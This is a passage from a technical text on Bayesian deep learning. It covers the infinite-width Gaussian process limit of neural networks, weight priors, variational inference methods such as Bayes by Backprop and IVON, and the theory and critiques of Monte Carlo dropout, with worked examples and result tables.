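Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, repeated Neal's argument layer by layer. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit and φ the function the unit applies to it. If the sums entering one layer are independent Gaussian processes with kernel K^(l−1), the sums entering the next are Gaussian processes with kernel

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,E\big[\varphi(z)\varphi(z')\big]$$

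where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances taken from K^(l−1). The recursion starts from K⁰(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d for inputs with d components. The weights into each layer have variance σ_w² divided by the width of the layer before, so their scale keeps pace with the width as in Neal's network.

For ReLU units, the expectation has a closed form. If z and z′ both have variance s² and their correlation is cos θ, then

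$$E[\varphi(z)\varphi(z')] = \frac{s^2}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

With σ_b = 0, σ_w² = 2 and inputs scaled so that K⁰(x,x) = 1, identical inputs have θ = 0 and the expectation is 1/2, so the variance stays at 1 in every layer. For two inputs at right angles, θ = π/2 and the expectation is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159, so the kernel value after one hidden layer is 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after two hidden layers, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten.

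These numbers affect predictions. Suppose the only training example is an input x with observed output 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. At x, the infinite network predicts 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.30. At an input at right angles to x, a network with one hidden layer predicts 0.29 ± 0.95, while a network with three predicts 0.55 ± 0.82. The outputs at the two inputs are more strongly correlated under the deeper prior, so the observation has more influence on the second prediction. As layers are added, the correlation in this example approaches 1 for any two inputs that do not point in opposite directions. The kernel then barely distinguishes between them, so adding layers does not necessarily improve the prior.

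Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so the inputs to each new layer are already exactly Gaussian. In a real network, all the layers are finite. The second-layer units all receive the same first-layer outputs, so they are not independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply to their sum. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for layers that grow together, possibly at different rates. They require the function φ to satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, so its output grows at most linearly with its input. ReLU and sigmoid units meet this condition, but an exponential unit does not.

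### How closely finite networks match the limit

A limit theorem does not specify how wide a network must be for the limit to be a good approximation. Matthews and colleagues compared exact Gaussian process predictions with those of finite Bayesian networks sampled by MCMC, and the two agreed closely on five of six data sets. The networks and data sets had to be small enough for accurate sampling, so large networks may behave differently. The agreement still suggests, as the group points out, that some published experiments with Bayesian networks would have given much the same results with a Gaussian process. They recommend including a Gaussian process as a routine comparison, which is good advice because it needs no approximation to the posterior when the data set is small.

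Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with networks trained by gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated classification as regression on the class labels so that they could keep the exact formulas. As the trained networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process, and the best Gaussian process often beat the best trained network. The Gaussian process's predicted variance was also strongly correlated with the trained network's errors. This correlation is encouraging, but it shows only that the variance is useful for ranking predictions, not that the error bars are the right size.

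All of these networks were fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before. Most image classifiers are convolutional and apply the same small filter at every position in the image. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the kernels of infinite networks outperform finite fully connected networks but do worse than finite convolutional ones, so the limit is a poorer substitute for the networks people usually choose for images.

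### Why a large Bayesian network need not overfit

The limit explains why Neal saw no need for a smaller network when data are scarce. With his scaling, a network with 1,000 hidden units and one with 10,000 have nearly the same prior over functions. Bayes' rule then gives them nearly the same predictions from the same data, so the extra 9,000 units do no harm. The infinite network in the example above is conditioned on only one observation, and its predictions are still uncertain away from it.

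Neal also objected on principle to matching the size of the network to the amount of data. Someone who believes a relationship is complicated should still believe it after seeing only ten examples, so a small data set is no reason to switch to a prior that contains only simple functions.

The argument depends on reducing the variance of each output weight as units are added. If the variance stays fixed, typical outputs under the prior are larger in larger networks, and adding units changes the predictions. The argument also shows only that predictions converge as the network grows. If the limiting Gaussian process describes the problem poorly, a wider network will approximate that poor description more closely.

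### What the limit loses

During ordinary training, hidden units learn to respond to patterns that help with the task, such as edges or textures in an image. This is called feature learning, and it disappears in Neal's infinite-width limit.

To see why, draw the weights into the hidden units first and leave the output weights random. Ignoring the bias, the output is then a Gaussian process with kernel

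$$\hat K(x,x') = \frac{\omega_v^2}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} h_j(x)h_j(x')$$

The likelihood and the predictions depend on the hidden units only through this average. When H is large, the average is almost certain under the prior to be close to its expected value K. Moving it by a fixed amount would require many units to be unusual in the same way, and the log prior probability of that falls in proportion to H. A fixed data set can raise the log-likelihood by only a limited amount. As H grows, the average therefore stays close to K under the posterior too, and in the limit the network uses the same kernel whatever the data are.

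The limit also makes the outputs independent. In a finite network, the outputs share hidden units, so when one output is unusually large in magnitude, the others tend to be too. With ten ReLU units and no biases, the squares of two outputs at the same input have a correlation of 0.14. With 1,000 units, the correlation is 0.0025, and in the limit it is zero. Training an infinite network to predict a building's electricity and heating together therefore gives the same predictions as training two separate networks, because a feature that helps with one target cannot help with the other.

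MacKay asked in a 1997 tutorial whether researchers who replaced neural networks with Gaussian processes had thrown out the baby with the bathwater. People had valued networks for discovering features in data, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel only smooths the data. The close agreement that Matthews and colleagues found suggests that little is lost by the replacement on small problems. The results for convolutional networks suggest that more is lost in image classification, though they do not isolate feature learning as the cause.

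Neal had already proposed one way to keep individual hidden units important. The Gaussian limit requires output weights with finite variance, so he considered priors without it, such as the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. The sum of H independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy and H times as wide, so the output weights must shrink by 1/H instead of 1/√H. With a standard Cauchy prior scaled this way, the expected number of output weights larger than 1 in absolute value is about 0.64 in any wide network. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/H, it is already about 10⁻²¹ for 100 units. Under the Cauchy prior, a few units can contribute a large share of the output, and the data can determine what those units respond to.

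The Cauchy and the Gaussian are both stable distributions, meaning that sums of independent copies keep the same shape. Neal thought that combining Gaussian and non-Gaussian stable priors looked most interesting for networks with more than one hidden layer. Without the Gaussian prior, the exact prediction formula no longer applies, so predictions again require sampling.

One layer can also stay narrow. Matthews and colleagues give the example of deep Gaussian processes, which feed the outputs of one Gaussian process into another. Only a few values pass between the stages, so the averaging that produces Gaussian behaviour does not happen there.

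Theories of wide networks that do learn features take a different limit. One approach divides the network's output by H instead of √H. When the divisor is √H, coordinated changes of size 1/√H in all H units are enough to change the output by a fixed amount, so each unit hardly changes during training. Dividing by H means that each unit has to change by a fixed amount to have the same effect, so the features continue to adapt however wide the network is. Another approach keeps Neal's scaling but lets the number of training examples grow in proportion to the width. The possible gain in log-likelihood then grows as fast as the loss in log prior probability from changing the kernel. This limit is often more realistic, because a layer with 512 units trained on 50,000 images is not wide compared with its data set.

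### The neural tangent kernel

A separate infinite-width result describes training by gradient descent instead of Bayesian inference. It uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x,x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where the gradients are with respect to all the weights. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) recounts that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, so the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. (Linearised Laplace uses the linear approximation around the trained weights.) With squared error and a very small learning rate, the average prediction has the same form as the mean of a Gaussian process, but *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that the kernel is Θ instead of K. The more important difference is in the spread of the predictions. Juengermann and colleagues explain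 that if we start from random weights and train only the last layer, the trained network is a draw from the exact posterior of Neal's Gaussian process. If we train all the layers, predictions from different random starts are still Gaussian, but their covariance mixes K and Θ and is not the posterior covariance.

### Are vague Gaussian priors good enough?

Practical Bayesian networks have finite width and usually a broad Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight. When some of these networks predicted badly, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) suggested that the prior was the cause (other explanations are discussed under the puzzle of cold posteriors). Tran and colleagues (2020) agreed and designed a replacement. They worked in function space, first deciding which functions are plausible and then finding a prior over weights that produces them. Gaussian processes are useful for this because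 their kernels have settings that are easy to interpret, such as the typical size of the output and the distance over which it varies. One can adjust the prior over weights until networks sampled from it resemble functions drawn from the chosen process.

Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov defended the vague prior the same year, arguing that a prior with little information about individual weights can still be informative about functions, because the architecture restricts what those weights can compute. For example, a convolutional network with random weights still applies the same filters across the whole image, so it treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears.

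Untrained networks provide some evidence for this. The slides *Bayesian Neural Networks from a Gaussian Process Perspective* report that a Gaussian kernel comparing images pixel by pixel reaches 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rises to 71% when the images first pass through a convolutional network with random weights, and a penalty on large weights adds another two percentage points. The architecture evidently contributes useful assumptions before any training. But 71% is far below the 89.6% that HMC reached with a trained posterior on the same kind of images, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from learning the features or from a better architecture.

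Izmailov and colleagues tested the prior more directly with HMC. They tried Gaussian priors with different variances on CIFAR-10 and the IMDB film reviews, drawing 40 samples from one chain for each setting. Very small variances hurt performance by holding the weights too close to zero. Large variances did little harm, and HMC outperformed a single network trained by SGD at every variance they tried.

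They suggest an explanation for why large variances do so little harm. In a two-class problem, the network gives one class a probability above 0.99 when its activation exceeds 4.6 in absolute value. If the prior gives the activation a standard deviation of 1, this happens about four times in a million. With a standard deviation of 10 it happens 65% of the time, and with 100, 96% of the time. Once the prior is wide enough, nearly every network drawn from it is very confident, and widening it further changes little. The networks in the posterior may be overconfident individually, but they are confident about different answers, so their average can still be well calibrated. This fits the group's observation that the probability of the correct class sometimes swung between near 0 and near 1 within one chain.

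The group also tested priors of different shapes on IMDB, this time with 80 samples from one chain for each prior. The Gaussian and the logistic, which has heavier tails, both had a variance of 1/40. A mixture prior combined two Gaussians centred on zero, with variances of 1/40 and 1/160.

| Prior over weights | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
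| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior was best on all three measures, but the differences are too small to establish a ranking from one short chain per prior. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters much more than the details of the prior over weights.

The experiments support the second half of that conclusion only for a narrow range of priors. All three priors treat the weights as independent, peak at zero and have similar widths, so they probably lead to similar functions. A prior designed in function space could make weights depend on each other and change the functions much more, but the experiments do not include one. The experiments also keep the architecture fixed, so they do not measure its effect. Their test data resembles the training data, whereas the same kind of prior can cause serious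 errors on corrupted images.

The better choice depends on what the user knows. In a small regression problem, an engineer may know roughly how large the output should be and how quickly it can change, and can express that knowledge as a prior in function space. For photographs, a sensible kernel is very hard to write down by hand. A classifier using the pixel-by-pixel kernel gets nearly half of CIFAR-10 wrong, even though the kernel defines a smooth prior over functions. For such data, the architecture is still the most effective known way to state prior knowledge, although it is difficult to say exactly what that knowledge is.

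## Variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout

Variational inference approximates the posterior over the weights with a distribution from a simple family chosen in advance, usually independent Gaussians. Gradient descent adjusts the distribution's centre and spread together to find the member of the family closest to the posterior, whereas a Laplace approximation estimates the spread after training, at a single point. Unlike HMC, variational inference needs only a minibatch for each step.

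### The objective

Call the simple distribution q(w). Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from another distribution r is

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = E_q\big[\log q(w) - \log r(w)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. We want q to have a small divergence from the posterior, which looks circular because nobody can compute the posterior. But substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior and rearranging gives

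$$\log p(D) = \mathcal L(q) + \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big), \qquad \mathcal L(q) = E_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The log evidence on the left does not depend on q, so raising 𝓛(q) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Apart from q, 𝓛(q) involves only the likelihood and the prior, which we know. Since the divergence is never negative, 𝓛(q) is at most the log evidence, which is why people call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

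The first term of 𝓛(q) is the average log-likelihood of networks drawn from q. On its own it would shrink q to a single point at the best fit. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For one weight with q = N(μ, σ²) and prior N(0, s²), the penalty is

$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac12$$

The μ² part is ordinary weight decay, and the logarithm makes narrow distributions expensive. With s = 1, a weight at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 costs 2.31. (Many practitioners multiply the KL term by a number below 1, which amounts to using a cold posterior.)

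### From message lengths to Bayes by Backprop

Hinton and van Camp arrived at this objective in 1993 through a compression problem. Suppose a sender has to transmit the training outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit the weights of a trained network and then its errors. Exact weights make the message long, so the sender gives each weight only as precisely as the data require. Hinton and van Camp showed that a weight known only up to a distribution q adds KL(q‖p) to the message length, where p is the prior that both sides agreed on. The weight in the example adds 3.3 bits. The total message length is −𝓛(q), so the q that gives the shortest message is also the best variational approximation.

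Their exact gradients required a single hidden layer and linear outputs. In 2011, Graves estimated the gradients from randomly drawn weights instead, which works for any differentiable network. Blundell and colleagues simplified the estimate in 2015 and called their method Bayes by Backprop. It writes each weight as

$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1)$$

The randomness is now all in ε, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with μ and σ. If g is the gradient of −log p(D|w) at the sampled weight, the gradients of −𝓛(q) are

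$$\text{for } \mu:\; g + \frac{\mu}{s^2}, \qquad \text{for } \sigma:\; \varepsilon g + \frac{\sigma}{s^2} - \frac1\sigma$$

For example, suppose a single weight has −log p(D|w) = 50(w − 1)², a prior with s = 1, and current values μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. A draw of ε = 1 gives w = 0.7 and g = −30, so the gradient for σ is −34.8 and the update widens q. A draw of ε = −1 gives w = 0.3 and g = −70, so the gradient is 65.2 and the update narrows q. The average gradient, 15.2, correctly narrows q, but gradients from single draws can differ even in sign. Researchers have cited this noise as one reason for the slow progress of variational methods in large networks.

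Training settles when the average gradients are zero. For σ, that condition is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = E_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2}\big(-\log p(D \mid w)\big)\right] + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A diagonal Laplace approximation uses the same formula with the curvature at the peak. Variational inference averages the curvature over the region that q covers, so a narrow dip in the loss has less influence. In the example, the curvature is 100 everywhere, and both methods give the exact posterior, with mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.0995.

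Storing μ and σ doubles the number of trainable parameters, and Gillis and Trappenberg add that the method takes significantly more computation in both training and prediction.

### What independent weights cost

A full covariance matrix would be as large as MacKay's A, so most variational methods make the mean-field assumption that the weights are independent. Under this assumption, the best q fits inside the posterior rather than matching it, because the divergence is averaged over q. It heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises it for missing regions where the posterior has plenty.

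Two weights with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 form the ridge from Neal's sampling example. The closest independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.98² = 0.04, or a standard deviation of only 0.2. An output equal to the sum of the weights has a true standard deviation of 1.99, and one equal to their difference has a true standard deviation of 0.20, but the approximation gives 0.28 for both. Mean-field error bars can therefore be too small by a factor of seven for one output and 40% too large for another.

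A second drawback is that variational training can switch off hidden units, which Trippe and Turner described in 2018 as over-pruning. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights, each adding 2.31 to the KL penalty as above, for a total of 231. Returning those weights to the prior reduces their penalty to zero, but the unit then becomes random. Holding its output weight within 0.01 of zero, so that it cannot disturb the output, adds a penalty of about 4. Training therefore keeps the unit active only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by roughly 230.

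Some of this is the usual Occam penalty, but independence makes it worse. Under the exact posterior, units that the data do not determine can vary widely as long as their effects cancel at the training inputs. The effects of independent weights cannot cancel in this way, so every spare unit adds noise to the fit until its output weight goes to zero, and then it contributes no uncertainty anywhere. Neal had found that extra units were harmless under exact inference. But Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for fully connected regression networks with tanh-like units, the best mean-field predictions approach those of the prior as the network widens.

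### Missing uncertainty between clusters

If the training data form two separate clusters, error bars should widen in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian cannot always produce this widening in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the line segment between two inputs passes through the origin, the output variance at any point on it closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it can be at most 0.14 at such a point, however far apart the inputs are. A similar bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles.

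The main step of the proof is short. Fix the weights into the hidden units. With independent output weights vⱼ, the variance of the output is

$$\text{Var} f(x) = \text{Var}(b) + \sum_j \text{Var}(v_j)\,h_j(x)^2$$

Each hⱼ is a ReLU of a linear function, so its square is convex. The sum is therefore convex too and cannot have a hump between the clusters. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that could cancel the variance near the data and leave it large in the gap. Uncertainty in the first layer adds a further contribution, which is not convex but still obeys the weaker bound. The result depends only on the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or prior cannot avoid it.

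The exact posterior does not have this problem. Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to a regression task with two clusters of data. HMC gave error bars that widened clearly in the gap between the clusters and were almost indistinguishable from those of the infinite-width Gaussian process. Mean-field inference was as confident in the gap as at the data.

In principle, a second hidden layer removes the limitation. One second-layer unit can carry the mean prediction and another the desired standard deviation. Multiplying the second unit by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1 produces any continuous variance function, even with independent weights. But training does not find such solutions. In networks of various depths, the mean-field error bars were often about ten times smaller than those of the infinite-width Gaussian process between the clusters, and somewhat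 larger at the clusters. When the group started training from a distribution that already had the right shape, maximising the ELBO removed the hump, which suggests that the objective is at fault as well as the optimiser.

The consequences are easiest to see in active learning, where the model picks which examples to label next. The group used a ship propulsion data set with 11,934 examples. They started with five randomly chosen labelled examples and added 50 more one at a time, each time picking the one with the largest predicted variance. The table gives the test error. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

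| Method | How it chose examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field inference | at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

In active learning with one hidden layer, choosing points by mean-field variance was six times worse than choosing them at random. The method repeatedly chose points from clusters far from the origin and never from the nearest ones, where its error bars could not grow. The group picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but not how often it arises.

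Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Their evidence included accuracy on ImageNet, whereas Foong and colleagues compared error bars with exact ones on small regression problems. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can predict well on average and still miss uncertainty where the test set has no examples.

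### IVON

By the early 2020s, many researchers had concluded that variational training could not give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates in large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) set out to refute this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, using an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). IVON still uses independent Gaussians but changes how training finds them. An earlier version had won the 2021 competition to match HMC's predictions.

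IVON resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. AdamW is the common variant with a separate weight decay. IVON stores a mean m and a curvature h for each weight and repeats these steps:

1. Draw weights w from the current Gaussian and compute the minibatch gradient ĝ of the average loss there.
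2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
3. Update the running averages g and h with the new values, using a correction that keeps the variance positive.
4. Move the mean by m ← m − η(g + δm)/(h + δ), where η is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay.
5. Set σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)).

The last step is the condition for σ derived above, with δ = 1/(Ns²). The curvature estimate uses the same product of noise and gradient that Bayes by Backprop computes, so it needs no extra pass through the network. IVON averages this estimate over many thousands of steps, which removes most of its noise, and uses the average to set both the step size and the spread.

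On ImageNet, the group trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 26 million weights, for 200 epochs.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | −1.018 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | −0.917 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | −0.884 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.022 | −0.869 |

SGD is a fairer comparison than AdamW, which Shen and colleagues concede might have done better with a different damping setting. Most of the accuracy gain comes from where IVON puts the mean. Averaging mainly improves calibration, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it cut the ECE from 0.152 to 0.021. But for a small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.060.

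The group also trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on 49 billion tokens (pieces of text). They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower is better. With 773 million weights, IVON reached 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. Its lead was 0.4 at 355 million weights and 0.2 at 125 million. These are the first results for variational training at this scale, and they refute the claim that it cannot match ordinary optimisers. They are much weaker evidence about how well it estimates uncertainty. The gain from 13.0 to 12.6 is only 0.03 in log-likelihood per token, and averaging over sampled networks lowered perplexity further only with more than eight samples.

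Shen and colleagues say that IVON needs nearly the same computing resources as Adam. That is accurate for the image classifiers, but training GPT-2 took about 20% longer with IVON than with Adam. The model with 125 million weights took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0, and the model with 355 million took 44.7 hours instead of 37.5. The larger model also needed 27.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 23.7.

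IVON also needs a sensible starting value for h. In a test on CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy, while 0.001 gave 9.9%, no better than guessing. With 50,000 images, the formula for σ gives an initial spread of 0.006 when h starts at 0.5 and 0.13 when it starts at 0.001, and the larger spread adds enough noise to prevent the network from learning. The failed network still had the lowest ECE in the test, 0.003, because it gave every class a probability near 10%.

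### Predicting without sampling

Averaging 64 samples takes 64 passes through the network for every prediction. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace them with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every activation. If a weight and its input are independent, with means μ_w and μ_x, their product has mean μ_wμ_x and variance

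$$(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2$$

Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) computes means and variances layer by layer. For example, a weight of 2 ± 0.1 (mean ± standard deviation) and an input of 3 ± 0.5 give a product of 6 ± 1.05, and a linear layer adds up many such products. For a ReLU, CVP computes the exact mean and variance of the output for a Gaussian input, so an input of 0 ± 1 gives 0.40 ± 0.58. An earlier method by Li and colleagues linearised the ReLU, which would leave this mean at 0, so uncertainty in one layer never changed the average activations in the next. CVP has a similar rule for the layers that normalise activations. It ignores correlations between activations, and the resulting errors build up with depth, so it multiplies the variances at key layers by constants fitted on held-out data.

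One CVP pass takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. On Shen and colleagues' ImageNet networks, it gave an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.014, at least as good as the published average over 64 samples. But temperature scaling, which only divides the outputs before the softmax by one number fitted on held-out data, lowered the mean network's ECE to 0.013. Temperature scaling is therefore enough when the only goal is a low ECE on familiar data.

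CVP is more useful for deciding which predictions to trust. The next table gives the largest percentage of inputs that each method could answer while keeping its error rate on those inputs below 0.5%.

| Task | Mean weights | With temperature scaling | 4 samples | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| Questions about images (ViLT model) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
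| Statements about pairs of images | 8.5 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |

The differences between CVP and four samples are within the noise, so its advantage over them is speed. On the questions about images, both answered about four times as many inputs as the mean network, which is a benefit of the learned variances. CVP roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction, and Wieczorek and colleagues have not yet applied it to models that generate text.

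### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout was originally a method for reducing overfitting. During training, it sets each hidden unit to zero with probability p, independently for every example, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. For prediction, practitioners usually keep all the units and multiply the weights by 1 − p to compensate.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people who trained this way had been doing variational inference without knowing it. Zeroing a unit is equivalent to zeroing all the weights that lead out of it. So let M be a layer's trained weight matrix and define the random matrix

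$$W = M\,\text{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

This is a distribution q over weights, with M as its adjustable parameters. The ELBO needs the expected log-likelihood under q, and a single random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of it, which is the loss that dropout training already computes. The KL term is approximately (1 − p)ℓ²‖M‖²/2 plus a constant, where 1/ℓ² is the prior variance, and that is weight decay. Matching the two objectives, with weight decay λ and N examples, also determines the inverse noise variance:

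$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Gal and Ghahramani describe the posterior being approximated as that of a deep Gaussian process, which their finite network represents approximately.

The practical proposal, Monte Carlo dropout, is to leave dropout on when predicting. Run the network T times on the same input x with fresh random masks, and call the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac1\tau + \frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \text{mean}^2$$

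Suppose five passes give 2.1, 1.7, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.4, and τ = 25. Their mean is 2.1. Their variance, 0.076, is the epistemic part, and the noise adds 1/τ = 0.04, so the prediction is 2.1 ± 0.34. The method is appealing because it works on any network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression data sets, mostly with 50 hidden units. It had a higher log-likelihood on all ten than both Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, which propagates means and variances during training. It also had the lowest squared error, or tied for the lowest, on nine. On Boston housing, the log-likelihoods were −2.46 for dropout, −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for Graves's method.

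Dropout explains only part of those scores. The group tuned τ on validation data and used dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005, so the noise level could account for much of the predicted spread. With a dropout rate of zero on Boston housing, the log-likelihood was −2.59, so the random masks improved it by 0.13.

The group also tested how the uncertainty behaves. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran a digit classifier 100 times on each rotated image. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7. For the middle images, the probabilities varied between passes over almost the entire range from 0 to 1, even when the average favoured one class. In a simple game, an agent that chose actions using one random dropout pass reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored at random.

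### Objections to dropout

Ian Osband raised the best-known objection in 2016, which is that the spread does not shrink as data accumulate. Take a single linear unit with output zwx, where z is the random mask. Its variance is

$$p(1-p)\,w^2x^2$$

and the number of examples does not appear. Let the true output at x = 1 be 2, with observation noise of standard deviation 1. Dropout training with p = 0.1 settles at w = 2, so the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 4) = 0.6. Under a vague prior, the exact posterior gives 0.32 after ten observations and 0.01 after 10,000, whereas dropout gives 0.6 both times. If the noise were ten times larger, the right answer after ten observations would be 3.2, and dropout would still give 0.6.

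Width affects the spread. Dividing the same signal among 100 identical inputs, each with its own mask, reduces the spread to about 0.07. At a fixed dropout rate p, the spread therefore depends on the architecture and the value of p, and does not measure how much the network has learned. Larger networks have the same problem. As the number of training examples N grows, the likelihood outweighs the KL term, and training minimises the average loss under random masks. More examples of the same kind do not move the minimum of that loss.

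The spread stays at 0.6 even when τ, ℓ and p are held fixed, as they are supposed to be. The formula for τ then requires the weight decay λ to shrink in proportion to 1/N, which only lets w get closer to 2.

Foong and colleagues found the same failure in practice. In their active learning test, dropout kept choosing examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. With one hidden layer, its error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choice. They also proved that if the inputs are not dropped, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout has a convex variance function, so it can never be more uncertain between two clusters than at the more uncertain of the two. This restriction is tighter than the one for mean-field Gaussians.

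In 2018, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani objected to the derivation itself. Under dropout, a weight is either exactly zero or its trained value. A Gaussian prior, like any continuous distribution, assigns zero probability to any single point, so the KL divergence from it is infinite and the ELBO is minus infinity for every M. The Gaussian formula above gives the same result, because log(s/σ) grows without limit as σ goes to zero. Variational Gaussian dropout, a related method that multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise, has a different problem. Its prior does not integrate to a finite number, so the resulting posterior may not be a probability distribution.

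### How far the replies go

The standard reply to Osband is that p is a parameter of q, so one should fit it to the data like q's other parameters. Users can try several dropout rates and keep the one with the best validation log-likelihood. Concrete Dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced in 2017, avoids this search. It replaces the on-off mask with a continuous variable that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so gradient descent can adjust p along with the weights. The objective then includes the entropy of the mask, which favours rates near one half, while the likelihood favours smaller rates as the amount of data grows.

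Fitting the dropout rate makes the spread shrink as data accumulate, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight example, the best rate is p = 1/(1 + e^{2N}) if we ignore the prior. With three observations, that is 0.0025, and the spread is 0.10 instead of 0.58. With ten, the spread is 0.0001 instead of 0.32. A mask can only keep or remove a whole weight, so it poorly describes a weight known to within 10%, and the fitted rate soon falls to nearly zero. In a real network, many small weights share one rate, and the spread collapses later.

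The reply to Hron and colleagues is that the infinite part of the KL divergence does not depend on M. One can therefore replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian, discard the large constant, and train with the same gradients as before. Hron and colleagues themselves proposed a modified divergence that justifies this training procedure, but the objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, so one cannot use its value to compare models as MacKay did. Neither the narrow Gaussians nor the modified divergence affects the convexity result, which holds for any dropout rate.

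The other defence of dropout is that it often predicts well. Shen and colleagues compared it with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20 and a fixed dropout rate of 0.05.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 91.9% | 0.040 | −0.288 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.053 | −0.289 |
| Linearised last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.033 | −0.284 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.008 | −0.242 |
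| IVON | 92.7% | 0.008 | −0.219 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 93.6% | 0.014 | −0.198 |
| Average of 5 IVON runs | 94.4% | 0.029 | −0.179 |

Dropout matched IVON's ECE and was far better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop, which follows variational inference more closely. This is a good reason to use dropout when the test data resemble the training data, but it doesn't show that the spread of dropout's predictions measures how much the network has left to learn. The two methods that averaged five separately trained networks had the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although neither had the lowest ECE.

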